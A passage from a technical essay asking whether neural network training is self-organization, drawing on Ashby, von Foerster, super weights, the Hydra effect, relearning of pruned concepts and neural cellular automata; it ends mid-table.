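Locality is therefore a poor criterion for self-organization. With a weak enough nudge, equilibrium propagation makes practically the same weight changes as backpropagation would, so the two methods would produce the same circuits, abilities and values. By this criterion, though, only the network trained with equilibrium propagation would count as self-organized. A biologist who cares about how a process runs may accept that distinction, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to predict what the network will do.

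All of these methods impose an objective on the network. Predictive coding fixes the output at a target, equilibrium propagation nudges it toward one, Eaton's version attaches a preference to it, and SOLO gives the target to every module. Nobody gives a school of fish a target shape and measures how far the school is from it. This is a much bigger difference between training and schooling than where the computation happens.

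### Guided self-organization

Some researchers study self-organizing systems that have an objective. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) discusses *guided self-organization*, which combines self-organization with deliberate design. *Guiding the Self-organization of Random Boolean Networks* (2010) explains that the aim is to steer a self-organizing system to a state that people want.

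Robots provide the closest parallel to training. *Development of goal-oriented behavior in self-learning robots* (Martius and Herrmann, 2011) starts with a rule that specifies no goal. The rule balances how sensitively a robot's movements respond to its sensors against how predictable their consequences are, and this alone produces coordinated movement. The paper then adds rewards or teaching signals, which are meant to steer the robot's exploration without replacing it.

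If the rewards stop, the robot keeps moving and exploring. If a developer removes the loss from gradient descent, every slope becomes zero and the weights stop changing, apart from any shrinkage due to weight decay. This test is too strict to show that training has no self-organizing dynamics of its own for the loss to steer, because a pan of oil also stops circulating when someone turns off the heat. It is better to ask how specific the outside influence is.

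*Generating functionals for guided self-organization* (2013) offers a useful standard here. It places guided self-organization between fully designed processes and those with no objective. The target should be a generic principle, often from information theory, and the system's actual functions should arise from it indirectly.

The term "guided self-organization" probably fits pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, reasonably well. Predicting the next token is a fairly generic objective, and grammar, arithmetic and induction heads all arise as indirect results. The fit isn't perfect, since each token in the training text is also a specific right answer. The term is probably strained for later stages such as reinforcement learning from human ratings, because people directly rate the behaviour they want.

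The name also has a practical implication. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) notes that the configuration people want won't always be the system's natural attractor. A system steered to a configuration that isn't an attractor could drift away once the steering stops. A network's weights stay fixed after training because the process that changes them has also stopped, but they may drift if someone resumes training with a different objective.

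### Kohonen's self-organizing map

One kind of neural network has "self-organizing" in its name. The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map in the 1980s. It arranges units on a grid so that nearby units respond to similar inputs:

1. Give each unit a random list of weights, with one weight for each number in an input.
2. Choose an example from the data and measure how far each unit's weights are from it.
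3. Pick the unit with the closest weights as the winner.
4. Move the winner's weights part of the way toward the example, and move those of its neighbours on the grid by less.
5. Repeat with other examples, gradually reducing the size of the steps and of the neighbourhood.

Suppose that four units stand in a row, with one weight each, and the example is 0.8. The winner moves half of the way toward it and its immediate neighbours a quarter:

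| Unit | Weight before | Distance from 0.8 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 2 (winner) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Unit 1 moves more than the winner, even though the example was far from its weight, because it is next to the winner. After many examples, the weights usually end up in order along the row. Whether they run upward or downward depends on the random start and the order of the examples, so this is the kind of symmetry breaking Turing described. Nobody supplies a right answer for any unit, and Kohonen didn't derive the procedure from a loss.

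But the third step is global, because choosing a winner means comparing every unit in the network. The units could instead select the winner by inhibiting one another, as many models of the brain assume, but each would then have to influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The step size and neighbourhood also shrink on a schedule that someone set in advance. Unlike equilibrium propagation, which has local updates and an imposed target, Kohonen's map has no target but needs a comparison across the whole network.

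Some designs mix central and local control. Kazanskii (2026), in *FlowGenesis*, trained weights by gradient descent but let each neuron's recent activity influence the size of the network. The method split neurons whose average activity kept changing a lot between batches and removed neurons whose activity was low and changed little. Networks that started at different sizes ended up with similar numbers of neurons on the same dataset, without a preset target. Some decisions were still central, because the method ranked eligible neurons against one another before adding or removing any, and Kazanskii chose the thresholds and size limits.

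### A local rule against gradient descent

*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of self-organization and gradient descent. Vock and Meisel gave a network a local rule unrelated to its task and ran the rule alongside ordinary training.

The network had nine hidden layers and took images of handwritten digits as input. In such a network, activity fades from layer to layer when the connections are weak and grows when they are strong. At the critical point between the two, activity passes through the layers without systematically fading or growing.

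Vock and Meisel located the critical point with two measures. The branching parameter σ is the activity in the output layer divided by the activity in the input layer, and equals 1 at the critical point. The Lyapunov exponent λ₀ is the average rate per layer at which the network amplifies a tiny change in its input. It is negative if such changes shrink, positive if they grow, and zero at the critical point.

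The rule is *homeostatic*, meaning that it keeps each neuron's activity near a set level, as a thermostat does with temperature. Activity here means how much a neuron's output varies across a batch of images. If it is below a threshold, the rule strengthens some of the neuron's incoming connections, chosen at random, by a small fixed amount. Otherwise, the rule weakens them. At each step of the main experiment, the rule was applied to half of the neurons and adjusted 1% of each one's incoming connections.

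Vock and Meisel started networks with 1,600 neurons per hidden layer at many connection strengths. In the weakest networks, activity vanished within a few layers, and in the strongest it grew from layer to layer. Under the rule alone, all of them moved to the same critical state, with σ at 1, λ₀ close to 0 and the same average connection strength. This state was therefore an attractor, and the networks reached it without any measurement of σ or λ₀.

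All the neurons share one threshold, which Vock and Meisel set to the average activity of the input layer. The rule thus pushes every neuron toward the input's level of activity. Because σ compares the output's activity with the input's, the rule comes close to building in a σ of 1. The Lyapunov exponent is better evidence, because nothing in the rule specifies how the network amplifies small changes. The shared threshold is also a piece of global information, though a very simple one.

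The rule on its own can't teach a network to recognize digits, because it doesn't use the labels. Vock and Meisel therefore used gradient descent to train networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, and applied the rule after each step, at five strengths.

Without the rule, gradient descent pushed the network steadily away from the critical point, into the regime where small changes grow. The rule counteracted this, and at sufficient strength it held the network close to criticality throughout training. But accuracy was highest with gradient descent alone and fell as the rule got stronger. Vock and Meisel also compared the directions in which the two processes moved the weights and found a negative similarity, which became more negative as the rule got stronger. The rule was therefore partly undoing what gradient descent did.

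This result comes from one design on one easy task, and some of the lost accuracy may be due to the rule changing connections at random. Changing the same number of connections by the same amount, but in random directions, would show how much of the loss comes from noise. The negative similarity suggests real opposition, because random changes would have an average similarity of about zero.

If ordinary training were a form of self-organized criticality, gradient descent should have moved this network toward the critical point, but it moved it away. This result doesn't rule out criticality in other networks. In earlier work, Vock and Meisel found that successful modern networks tend to operate near the critical point, and that keeping a network there can improve learning.

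The earlier work also differed in that it combined the task and the closeness to criticality into one overall loss, and the two goals stopped conflicting. To resolve the conflict under the local rule, the newer work suggests adding a "global modulatory signal" that carries information about performance, which would make training a little more centralized.

### The objective and the internal design

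Haken's definition of self-organization helps to separate what developers impose from what they leave open. The definition, quoted by Nigmatullin and Prokopenko (2021) in *Thermodynamic Efficiency of Interactions in Self-Organizing Systems*, requires that nothing outside the system impose its "structure or functioning". Training does impose functioning, because it changes every weight to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. With respect to the objective, a trained network therefore has a central controller, and it would still have one if equilibrium propagation computed the weight changes.

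The training target does not fully determine a network's structure. In the two-weight chain, as in a deep linear network, the target fixes only the product of the weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. In larger networks, far more combinations of weights fit the target, which is why different seeds can lead to different circuits.

Even inside the network, control isn't evenly spread. Rosas and colleagues' second requirement, horizontality, is that no single component may determine how a large number of others develop. A language model's final readout matrix comes close to violating this, because every error signal passes back through it. Developers also shape the internal structure indirectly, through weight decay and the design of the attention mechanism, and they can shape it directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, added a term to BERT's loss that penalized attention between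 grammatically linked words. Developers leave most of a network's internal design unspecified because they rarely try to control it and seldom know what to ask for.

Steinhardt was concerned that order without a controller offers no obvious place to intervene. Training does offer one, because changing the objective changes the pressure on every weight at once. But that pressure acts on the network's outputs for its training examples, so it may not determine which of several internal solutions produces them. In the experiment with English questions, models with the same training data learned different rules for forming a question, and those rules fit the training questions equally well.

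## Whether trained networks survive and repair damage

A developer who finds an unwanted structure inside a network could try to cut it out, but this only works if the network doesn't make up for the loss. Seeley's decentralized systems keep working when they lose parts, and they can do so in different ways:

- **Tolerance.** The function survives because the lost parts were redundant or did little. A colony that loses a few foragers collects nearly as much food.
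- **Compensation.** The remaining parts immediately change what they do, as when other ants take over the foraging.
- **Regeneration.** The system rebuilds the lost structure, as a severed piece of *Hydra* does.

How a network responds to damage also depends on whether its weights are still changing in training or frozen, as they usually are once people are using the model. A frozen network can tolerate damage and compensate for it, but it can't restore lost weights.

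### Removing weights and layers

The simplest test of tolerance is pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that pretrained transformers can tolerate losing 30% to 50% of their weights without retraining. Past a sharp threshold, performance collapses. The method removes the smallest weights first, which contribute least, so some tolerance is expected.

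Transformers can also do without whole layers, largely because of how developers connect them. Each layer adds its output to a running total:

new total = old total + layer's contribution

Each layer adds to a running total, so removing one removes its contribution, but everything the earlier layers added still reaches the later ones. The two-weight chain has no such bypass, so setting either weight to zero makes its output zero. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues in which language models withstood having their layers swapped. The running total makes this tolerance less surprising, and because developers chose that design, the tolerance is weak evidence of self-organization.

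Larger cuts usually need retraining. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), removing up to 30% or 40% of the layers barely raised the final loss after the shortened models had trained on a new task. This shows what a network can learn with fewer layers, but doesn't test how well it withstands losing them without further training.

### Weights a model cannot lose

Some losses are fatal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a single weight in Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion of them, whose removal leaves it producing gibberish. They call it a *super weight*. For comparison, they kept the super weight and removed 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight:

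| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it produces one enormous activation that the running total carries through the rest of the model. So the design that lets a model survive the loss of a layer also spreads the effect of this one weight. Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions toward very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation alone recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

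Seeley's centralized systems fail in a similar way when they lose their manager, but a super weight isn't a manager. The activation it produces has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so it can't be gathering information and sending out decisions. It is more like a bolt that holds up a bridge, and it shows that a system without a controller can still have a single point of failure.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect, and the team concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. That may be right, but Yu and colleagues had already shown that very large weights can be harmless, so a search by size could easily have missed any super weights in those models.

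Super weights are also a poor choice of weights to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights they had classed as super weights in a smaller model, OLMo-1B, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

Larger parts can be just as critical. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of these experts seriously harms the output, especially in mathematical reasoning. So robustness depends on which parts are removed. Systems with a few hubs often survive random losses but fail when they lose a hub, and the correlation graphs that Liu and Wang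 drew for their digit networks had such hubs.

A network can also fail when all its parts are intact. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer. In image recognition, the changes can be too slight for a person to notice.

### Compensation by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a language model can respond to damage while producing an answer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much every layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output for an unrelated prompt and measured the other layers again.

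In one example, disabling attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute much more. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose that the disabled layer had contributed 1.0 to the score. If later layers restore 0.7, the net loss is only 0.3. But the same figures can come about in two ways:

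| | A backup takes over | A suppressor switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Before: removed part | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Before: later part | 0 | −0.7 |
| Before: total | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| After: removed part | 0 | 0 |
| After: later part | 0.7 | 0 |
| After: total | 0.7 | 0 |
| Net loss | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The usual measure of self-repair gives 0.7 in both cases, even though most of the function survives with a backup and none of it survives with a suppressor. The loss with a suppressor is small only because the suppressor had already cancelled most of the contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of the self-repair it found to suppressors, so "repair" can be a misleading word for the effect.

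Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, an effect called self-repair, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Some of the compensation comes from rescaling. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it divides the running total of its components' outputs by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 1. Removing the head would lower the score to 14, but if the smaller divisor raises every contribution by 2%, the score is 14.28. The model has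 recovered 0.28 without any other component taking over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

It isn't clear why the rest occurs. Researchers who saw similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 suspected dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so trains it to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, in which each layer adjusts the running total to bring it closer to the right answer. If an early head fails to do a job, its result is missing from the total, and a later head responds by supplying it. This would be fairly close to self-organization, because no part assigns the work, though every layer reads a total that all the earlier ones have written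 to. Rushing and Nanda also note evidence against this explanation, such as the fact that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

Patrawala and colleagues have since found a related process in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. The models learn this during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

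To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. Some compensation may therefore be a by-product of routine correction, which the models learned for other reasons. Routine correction can't be the whole explanation, since Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, where this correction is absent. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

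This correction could counteract developers' changes to a model as well as damage. Researchers can steer a model by strengthening one of its internal features, but they sometimes have to raise the feature to as much as ten times its normal maximum. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the next layer cancels much of any smaller increase.

In the Hydra effect, the model has to compensate for damage again on every prompt because its weights stay the same. The damaged part doesn't grow back, despite the effect's name.

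### Removed concepts that return

If training resumes, the weights can change, and a lost ability may come back. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small language models that they had trained to pick out the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and removed the top half. They then retrained the models on the same labelled examples. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave these results:

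| Stage | F1 score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 |
| After removal | 0.034 |
| After 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 |

The concept returned in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar things. These neurons kept some of their old role and also took on the new one.

The scores cover all kinds of names, not just places, so the removal had wrecked performance on the whole task rather than cutting out one concept. Lo and colleagues also compared targeted with random removal in DistilGPT2, another model, and found that the model recovered more slowly after random removal. However, random removal had halved the score, from 0.443 to 0.219, while targeted removal had only reduced it from 0.434 to 0.385. The slower recovery may simply reflect the greater damage.

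It is also unclear how much of the repair to credit to the network, since the retraining data labelled every place name. The deep linear network, which Saxe and colleagues solved exactly, helps to separate the two contributions. Suppose it has learned a pattern of strength 3 with two weights of 1.73, and someone sets the first weight to zero. Solving the same equations for three cases gives:

| Weights when training resumes | Strength of the pattern in the data | Result |
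|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.73 | 3 | Half strength after 0.20τ |
| 0.03 and 0.03 (almost nothing left) | 3 | Half strength after 1.33τ |
| 0 and 1.73 | 0 (pattern absent) | Nothing returns |

The surviving weight makes recovery almost seven times as fast as learning from scratch, but nothing returns unless the pattern is still in the data. The repaired network also differs from the original, with final weights of 1.36 and 2.20 instead of 1.73 and 1.73. In this simple case, the training signal determines what returns, and the surviving structure affects how fast and where it returns. Lo and colleagues' results fit this account, because the concept moved to neurons that already did something similar.

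A direct test would be to retrain the damaged network on data without place names and, for comparison, train a fresh network on the full data. If the concept returned in the damaged network, that would be good evidence that the network can rebuild it from what is left.

Even an undamaged network can lose an old skill when it is trained on a new task, a well-known problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network in training keeps a structure reliably only while the training signal supports it. *Hydra*, by contrast, regrows its form without anyone supplying examples of that form.

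For someone removing a dangerous ability, the main risk is therefore later training that rewards the ability again, by accident or on purpose. Checking the later data for obvious examples may not be enough. Gemini, for example, still learned traits that Engels and Nanda had tried to filter out of the data.

### Neural cellular automata

One kind of trained network regrows lost structure with its weights frozen. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained a grid of cells to grow from a single starting cell into a picture, such as a lizard. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four set its colour and transparency, and the other 12 have no preset meaning. At each step, a small network with about 8,000 weights uses the numbers in a cell and its eight neighbours to calculate how that cell's numbers should change. Every cell uses the same network.

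Training is as centralized as it is for a language model. The grid runs for several dozen steps, then backpropagation adjusts the shared weights to bring the result closer to the target picture. But after training, the weights stay fixed and each cell responds only to its neighbours. If someone erases part of the lizard, the remaining cells grow it back.

How well they do so depends on the training. Mordvintsev and colleagues compared three versions:

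| What the training required | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Grow the picture | Some patterns exploded or decayed, while others were almost stable or even regrew parts |
| Grow it and keep it stable | The patterns often regrew some damage, though nobody had trained them to |
| Recover from damage during training | The patterns regrew much better, especially near the centre |

In *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues (2021) used neural cellular automata to build three-dimensional structures in the game Minecraft. When they trained the system for regeneration, it could regrow parts of simple working machines. Local rules can therefore produce some regeneration without anyone training for it, but reliable regeneration came from training that rewarded it.

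Noise during training also helps. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ben Hartl, Sebastian Risi and Michael Levin gave such a system a memory that could store the target pixel by pixel. The system learned to store the picture when trained without noise, but with noise it learned rules that could rebuild the picture instead. Training for robustness can also produce odd results, such as the spare third eye that one pattern grew when Mordvintsev trained it to withstand damage to its eyes.

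In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) examined how eight trained lizards regrow. The cells never became completely still, even after the picture was finished. When the researchers erased a circular patch, the state of the whole grid moved away from its usual range and then gradually returned, as it would near an attractor. Recovery was significantly worse when they blocked small changes in cells far from the wound, even though most of the grid was still free to change, so distant cells were helping with the repair.

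The sizes of the cells' changes fit a log-normal distribution much better than a power law. These lizards are among the clearest cases of robust, locally controlled order in a trained network, but they show no sign of the scale-free activity that researchers have looked for as evidence of self-organization.

The trained lizard therefore meets the test of local control, although its training does not. The target picture serves as a template during training, but no cell has access to it afterwards. The same distinction between training and running applies to language models. A language model trained by backpropagation might still use decentralized processes when it runs, and a more local training method wouldn't guarantee such processes.

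The damage also differs between the two kinds of network. Erasing part of the lizard changes the cells' current numbers but not the rule they share. Nothing would restore the rule's 8,000 weights if they were damaged. Pruning a language model also damages its weights, so the lizard's recovery doesn't suggest that a pruned model should regrow. Erasing part of the lizard is more like disturbing a language model's activity while it runs, which the model partly compensates for.

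Some newer systems keep training while they run. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, presented at a 2025 conference on artificial life, several automata compete for space and learn by gradient descent as they grow. A language model that also kept learning during use could regain lost capabilities or values if its new experience rewarded them.

### Frozen and training networks compared

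| | Frozen weights | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | High for small weights and often for single layers, but losing one super weight can ruin a model | The same at first, though retraining can make up for losing a third of the layers |
| Compensation | Partial and uneven: about 70% at the middle layers of one model, and partly a side effect of rescaling | The same immediate response, until changes to the weights take over |
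| Regeneration | None for lost weights, though cellular automata can regrow an erased pattern | Lost abilities can return quickly if the training signal rewards them, and may fade if it doesn't |

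## Where the boundary of the self-organizing system lies

When a pruned network regains a lost ability in further training, one can say that the network repaired itself or that its developers repaired it. Which description is right depends on whether the training procedure and the data are part of the system or outside influences on it.

### Ashby's argument

This problem led Ashby to claim in 1962 that no machine organizes itself. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* explains his reasoning. Ashby defines a machine's organization as the rule that turns its present state into its next state, so a self-organizing machine must at least change that rule.

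Suppose that a machine stores a number and adds 1 to it at each step. There seem to be three ways it could change its own rule:

1. The rule could depend on the number, so that the machine adds 1 below 10 and subtracts 1 otherwise. Its behaviour changes at 10, but "add 1 below 10, otherwise subtract 1" is a single rule that applied all along. An observer who thought the rule had changed had only seen half of it.
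2. The rule could depend on an outside switch, with the machine adding when the switch is up and subtracting when it is down. The machine's rule now really changes, but whatever moves the switch is responsible.
3. The machine could include the switch and whatever moves it. This larger machine has one fixed rule again, such as "flip the switch every ten steps, and add or subtract accordingly".

A machine S can appear to organize itself only if a second machine, x, is coupled to it. *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes Ashby's conclusion: "Then the part S can be self-organizing within the whole S+x."

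Ashby had designed a machine like this, the homeostat, as a model of how living things adapt. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper explains that the homeostat has a few essential variables that must stay within a safe range. If one leaves that range, an upper level of the machine randomly resets the connections of the lower level. The homeostat survives if the new connections bring the variable back into range.

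Training has the same two levels. The weights are the network's rule for turning an input into an output, and gradient descent is the second machine, which changes that rule. Gradient descent uses much more information than the homeostat's upper level, which tries new connections at random. The network, gradient descent, the data and the loss together follow one fixed rule for the whole run, if the step number counts as part of the state.

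Shalizi objects that most people use "self-organization" to mean order arising in the states of the parts, which doesn't require the rules they follow to change. The reaction rates in Turing's cells stay the same while the pattern forms, and a fish follows the same rules before and after it joins a school.

Ashby seems to have accepted self-organization in this weaker sense. According to Berrisford, Ashby called a change from separate parts to joined parts "perfectly straightforward" and denied only that a machine could change itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Training is a change from bad to good, as defined by a loss that the weights don't determine.

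Ashby's definition was also a reaction to a much looser one. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the term in the 1950s meant a system that changes its basic structure in response to its experience and environment. Every trained network meets that definition, so the definition leaves nothing to investigate. Ashby instead applied the term to the organism and its environment together.

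### Von Foerster's sealed box

The physicist Heinz von Foerster had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He told a 1959 conference on self-organizing systems that "there are no such things as self-organizing systems!" The talk is reprinted in his *Understanding Understanding* (2003).

Von Foerster imagined a sealed universe that contains a system and its environment. As the system organizes itself, its entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, the environment's entropy must rise at least as much, so the universe as a whole doesn't become more ordered. If the system alone is sealed off, its entropy can't fall. A smaller region inside it might become more ordered, but the same argument applies to that region once it is sealed off. Von Foerster kept the term "self-organizing", but only for systems that take both energy and order from their surroundings.

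The thermodynamics matters little for a neural network, since its computers have plenty of electricity. Von Foerster's more relevant point is that explaining why a system became more ordered requires asking how much of the order came from outside.

He also noticed how hard it is to define "inside" for a system with no physical boundary. An analyst who picks a region in advance may find that nothing organizes itself there. Defining the system as wherever order increases guarantees a positive result if order increases anywhere, but that result follows from the definition. The same problem arises when someone measures every layer of a network and afterwards calls the most ordered one the self-organizing part.

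To measure order, von Foerster used

R = 1 − H/Hmax

where *H* is the system's entropy and *Hmax* is the highest entropy it could have. Complete disorder gives an *R* of 0 and perfect order gives 1. A system organizes itself if *R* rises.

| System | H (bits) | Hmax (bits) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four possible states, all equally likely | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four possible states, two of them in equal use | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
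| Eight possible states, two of them in equal use | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |

*R* can rise because *H* falls, as between the first two rows, or because *Hmax* grows, as between the last two. Von Foerster allowed both, since a system can grow by adding parts, and if these fit into the existing order, *Hmax* rises while *H* stays the same. Pouring loose sand into a bucket, which he saw might seem to count as self-organization, would also raise *H*, unless someone placed every grain in line with the others.

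In a 1961 handout quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, Ashby took a stricter view. He counted only a fall in *H* as self-organization, because *Hmax* can rise only if someone redefines the system. In the table, an analyst could raise *R* from 0.50 to 0.67 by listing four more states that never occur. A developer could similarly raise a network's *R* by adding neurons that never activate.

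### A label that fits almost everything

Gershenson and Heylighen accept that self-organization depends on the observer, and show how easily a system can qualify as self-organizing if the test is a fall in entropy. For each state, they add up the probabilities of entering it from every state, including itself. Entropy can fall from some starting distributions if and only if at least one of these totals differs from 1.

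Suppose a system has two states, A and B. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in A if it is there, and a 50% chance of moving to A if it is in B. If both states are equally likely at first, the probability of A one step later is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88. If the system is certain to start in A, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. Whether the system organizes or disorganizes itself therefore depends on the initial probabilities of its states.

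Any system with an attractor can pass this test, including a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. So we learn very little about gradient descent from the fact that it passes too.

Ashby had made a similar point about selection. Most states of a machine are not equilibria, so every machine that moves toward an equilibrium selects, in the sense that it rejects many states and keeps a few. Shalizi thinks this goes too far, since some chaotic systems never settle, but believes Ashby "really was on to something".

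Depending on the definition, then, either nothing organizes itself or almost everything does. Gershenson and Heylighen suggest choosing the description that makes a system's behaviour easiest to predict. They also set a higher standard for artificial systems, whose purpose should arise from interactions among the parts and with their environment rather than being explicitly specified by designers. Ordinary training fails that standard because developers choose the loss in advance.

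### Four boundaries for a training run

An analyst could draw the boundary around a trained network in at least four places. In the table, the optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights, such as gradient descent.

| Inside | Outside | Does the outside impose order? | What "self-organizing" could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Optimizer, data, loss, developers and users | Yes, because training set the weights beforehand | How activity develops while the model runs, such as later layers making up for a disabled one |
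| Weights and optimizer | Data, loss, developers and users | Largely, because the data and loss say which outputs are wanted | Which of several equivalent solutions forms, such as the frequencies used for modular addition |
| The whole training run: weights, optimizer, data and loss | Developers, users and the people who wrote the text | Not during an uninterrupted run, but the data contain order from the start | When and in what sequence structures form |
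| The training run plus developers, users and text written by models | The rest of the world | Much less, because most of the influences are now inside | Feedback between models, users and later training data |

The boundary around the weights and optimizer is the most informative for studying how circuits form, because it separates what the data supply from what the network does with them. Drawing the boundary around the whole training run makes "no external control" almost true, but it also makes the training text part of the "self", so a network that copied its text word for word would count as self-organizing.

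If the code is fixed and the hardware always does the arithmetic in the same way, then

final weights = F(data, seed, settings)

where the settings include the network's design, the loss and the learning-rate schedule. Repeating the run would give exactly the same weights. The condition about hardware matters because computers round their results. In standard double precision, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 differs in the sixteenth decimal place depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Chips that work in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and training can amplify tiny differences, as Summers and Dinneen found when they changed a single starting weight.

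A deterministic process can still be self-organizing, since Turing's equations also determine the final pattern once the disturbances are known. Determinism does limit where a network's knowledge can come from. A 32-bit seed can select one of about 4 billion runs, but it contains no facts about the world, so a model that can name the capital of France must have got the fact from its data. The way the model stores the fact need not come from the data, because a calculation can produce arrangements that are absent from its inputs. For example, networks trained on modular addition can learn to use cosines, although the answers they are trained on contain none.

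The widest boundary also includes the developers. *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms* (Keller, 2009) describes a version of self-organization, popular among physicists, in which machines differ from organisms because they depend on an outside designer. Including the developers in the system removes this objection to calling a trained network self-organizing, but a bridge would also count as self-organizing if the system included its engineers.

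Still, some feedback is visible only at this scale. Suppose that a model uses a certain phrase twice as often as its training text does, and that the next model learns partly from text the first one wrote. People use the phrase in 1% of their sentences. If models write 20% of each new training set, the phrase's share of the text follows

new share = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2 × old share

and settles at about 1.3%. If models write 60%, the equation becomes

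new share = 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 2 × old share

and the share rises from 1% to 1.6%, then 2.3%, then 3.2%, until something else limits it. The threshold is at 50%, where doubling the phrase exactly makes up for the human text that dilutes it. The numbers are invented, but the positive feedback, threshold and limit are those of Turing's pattern, and no developer needs to have wanted the phrase. A value could spread in the same way. An analyst who studied only one network would see a model that had learned its text slightly too enthusiastically.

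### Knowledge-in and knowledge-out

One can ask where a system's complexity comes from instead of where the system ends. Krakauer and colleagues use this question to distinguish two kinds of emergence. In *knowledge-out* emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex, as when molecules form a crystal. In *knowledge-in* emergence, a system extracts its complexity from a complex environment, as brains and economies do.

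Krakauer and colleagues class language models as knowledge-in because the models learn from vast bodies of text. The more information about the world the text contains, the weaker the case for emergence. In the extreme case, a language model would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its environment and would not need a simpler internal model. They suggest that training may in effect "program" language models, with language as the programming language.

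Whether a system counts as knowledge-in or knowledge-out also depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. Krakauer and colleagues list flocking and Turing patterns as knowledge-in, because birds and living cells evolved. But Reynolds's simulated birds needed only three rules, and Turing's two chemicals were hypothetical. If the analyst takes the parts as given, both look like knowledge-out. So classing language models as knowledge-in doesn't rule out self-organization inside them.

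For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence always requires a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system does. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. They say that the term usually applies when at least some of five conditions hold, and they discuss evidence for each:

| Condition | What it means | Evidence in neural networks |
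|---|---|---|
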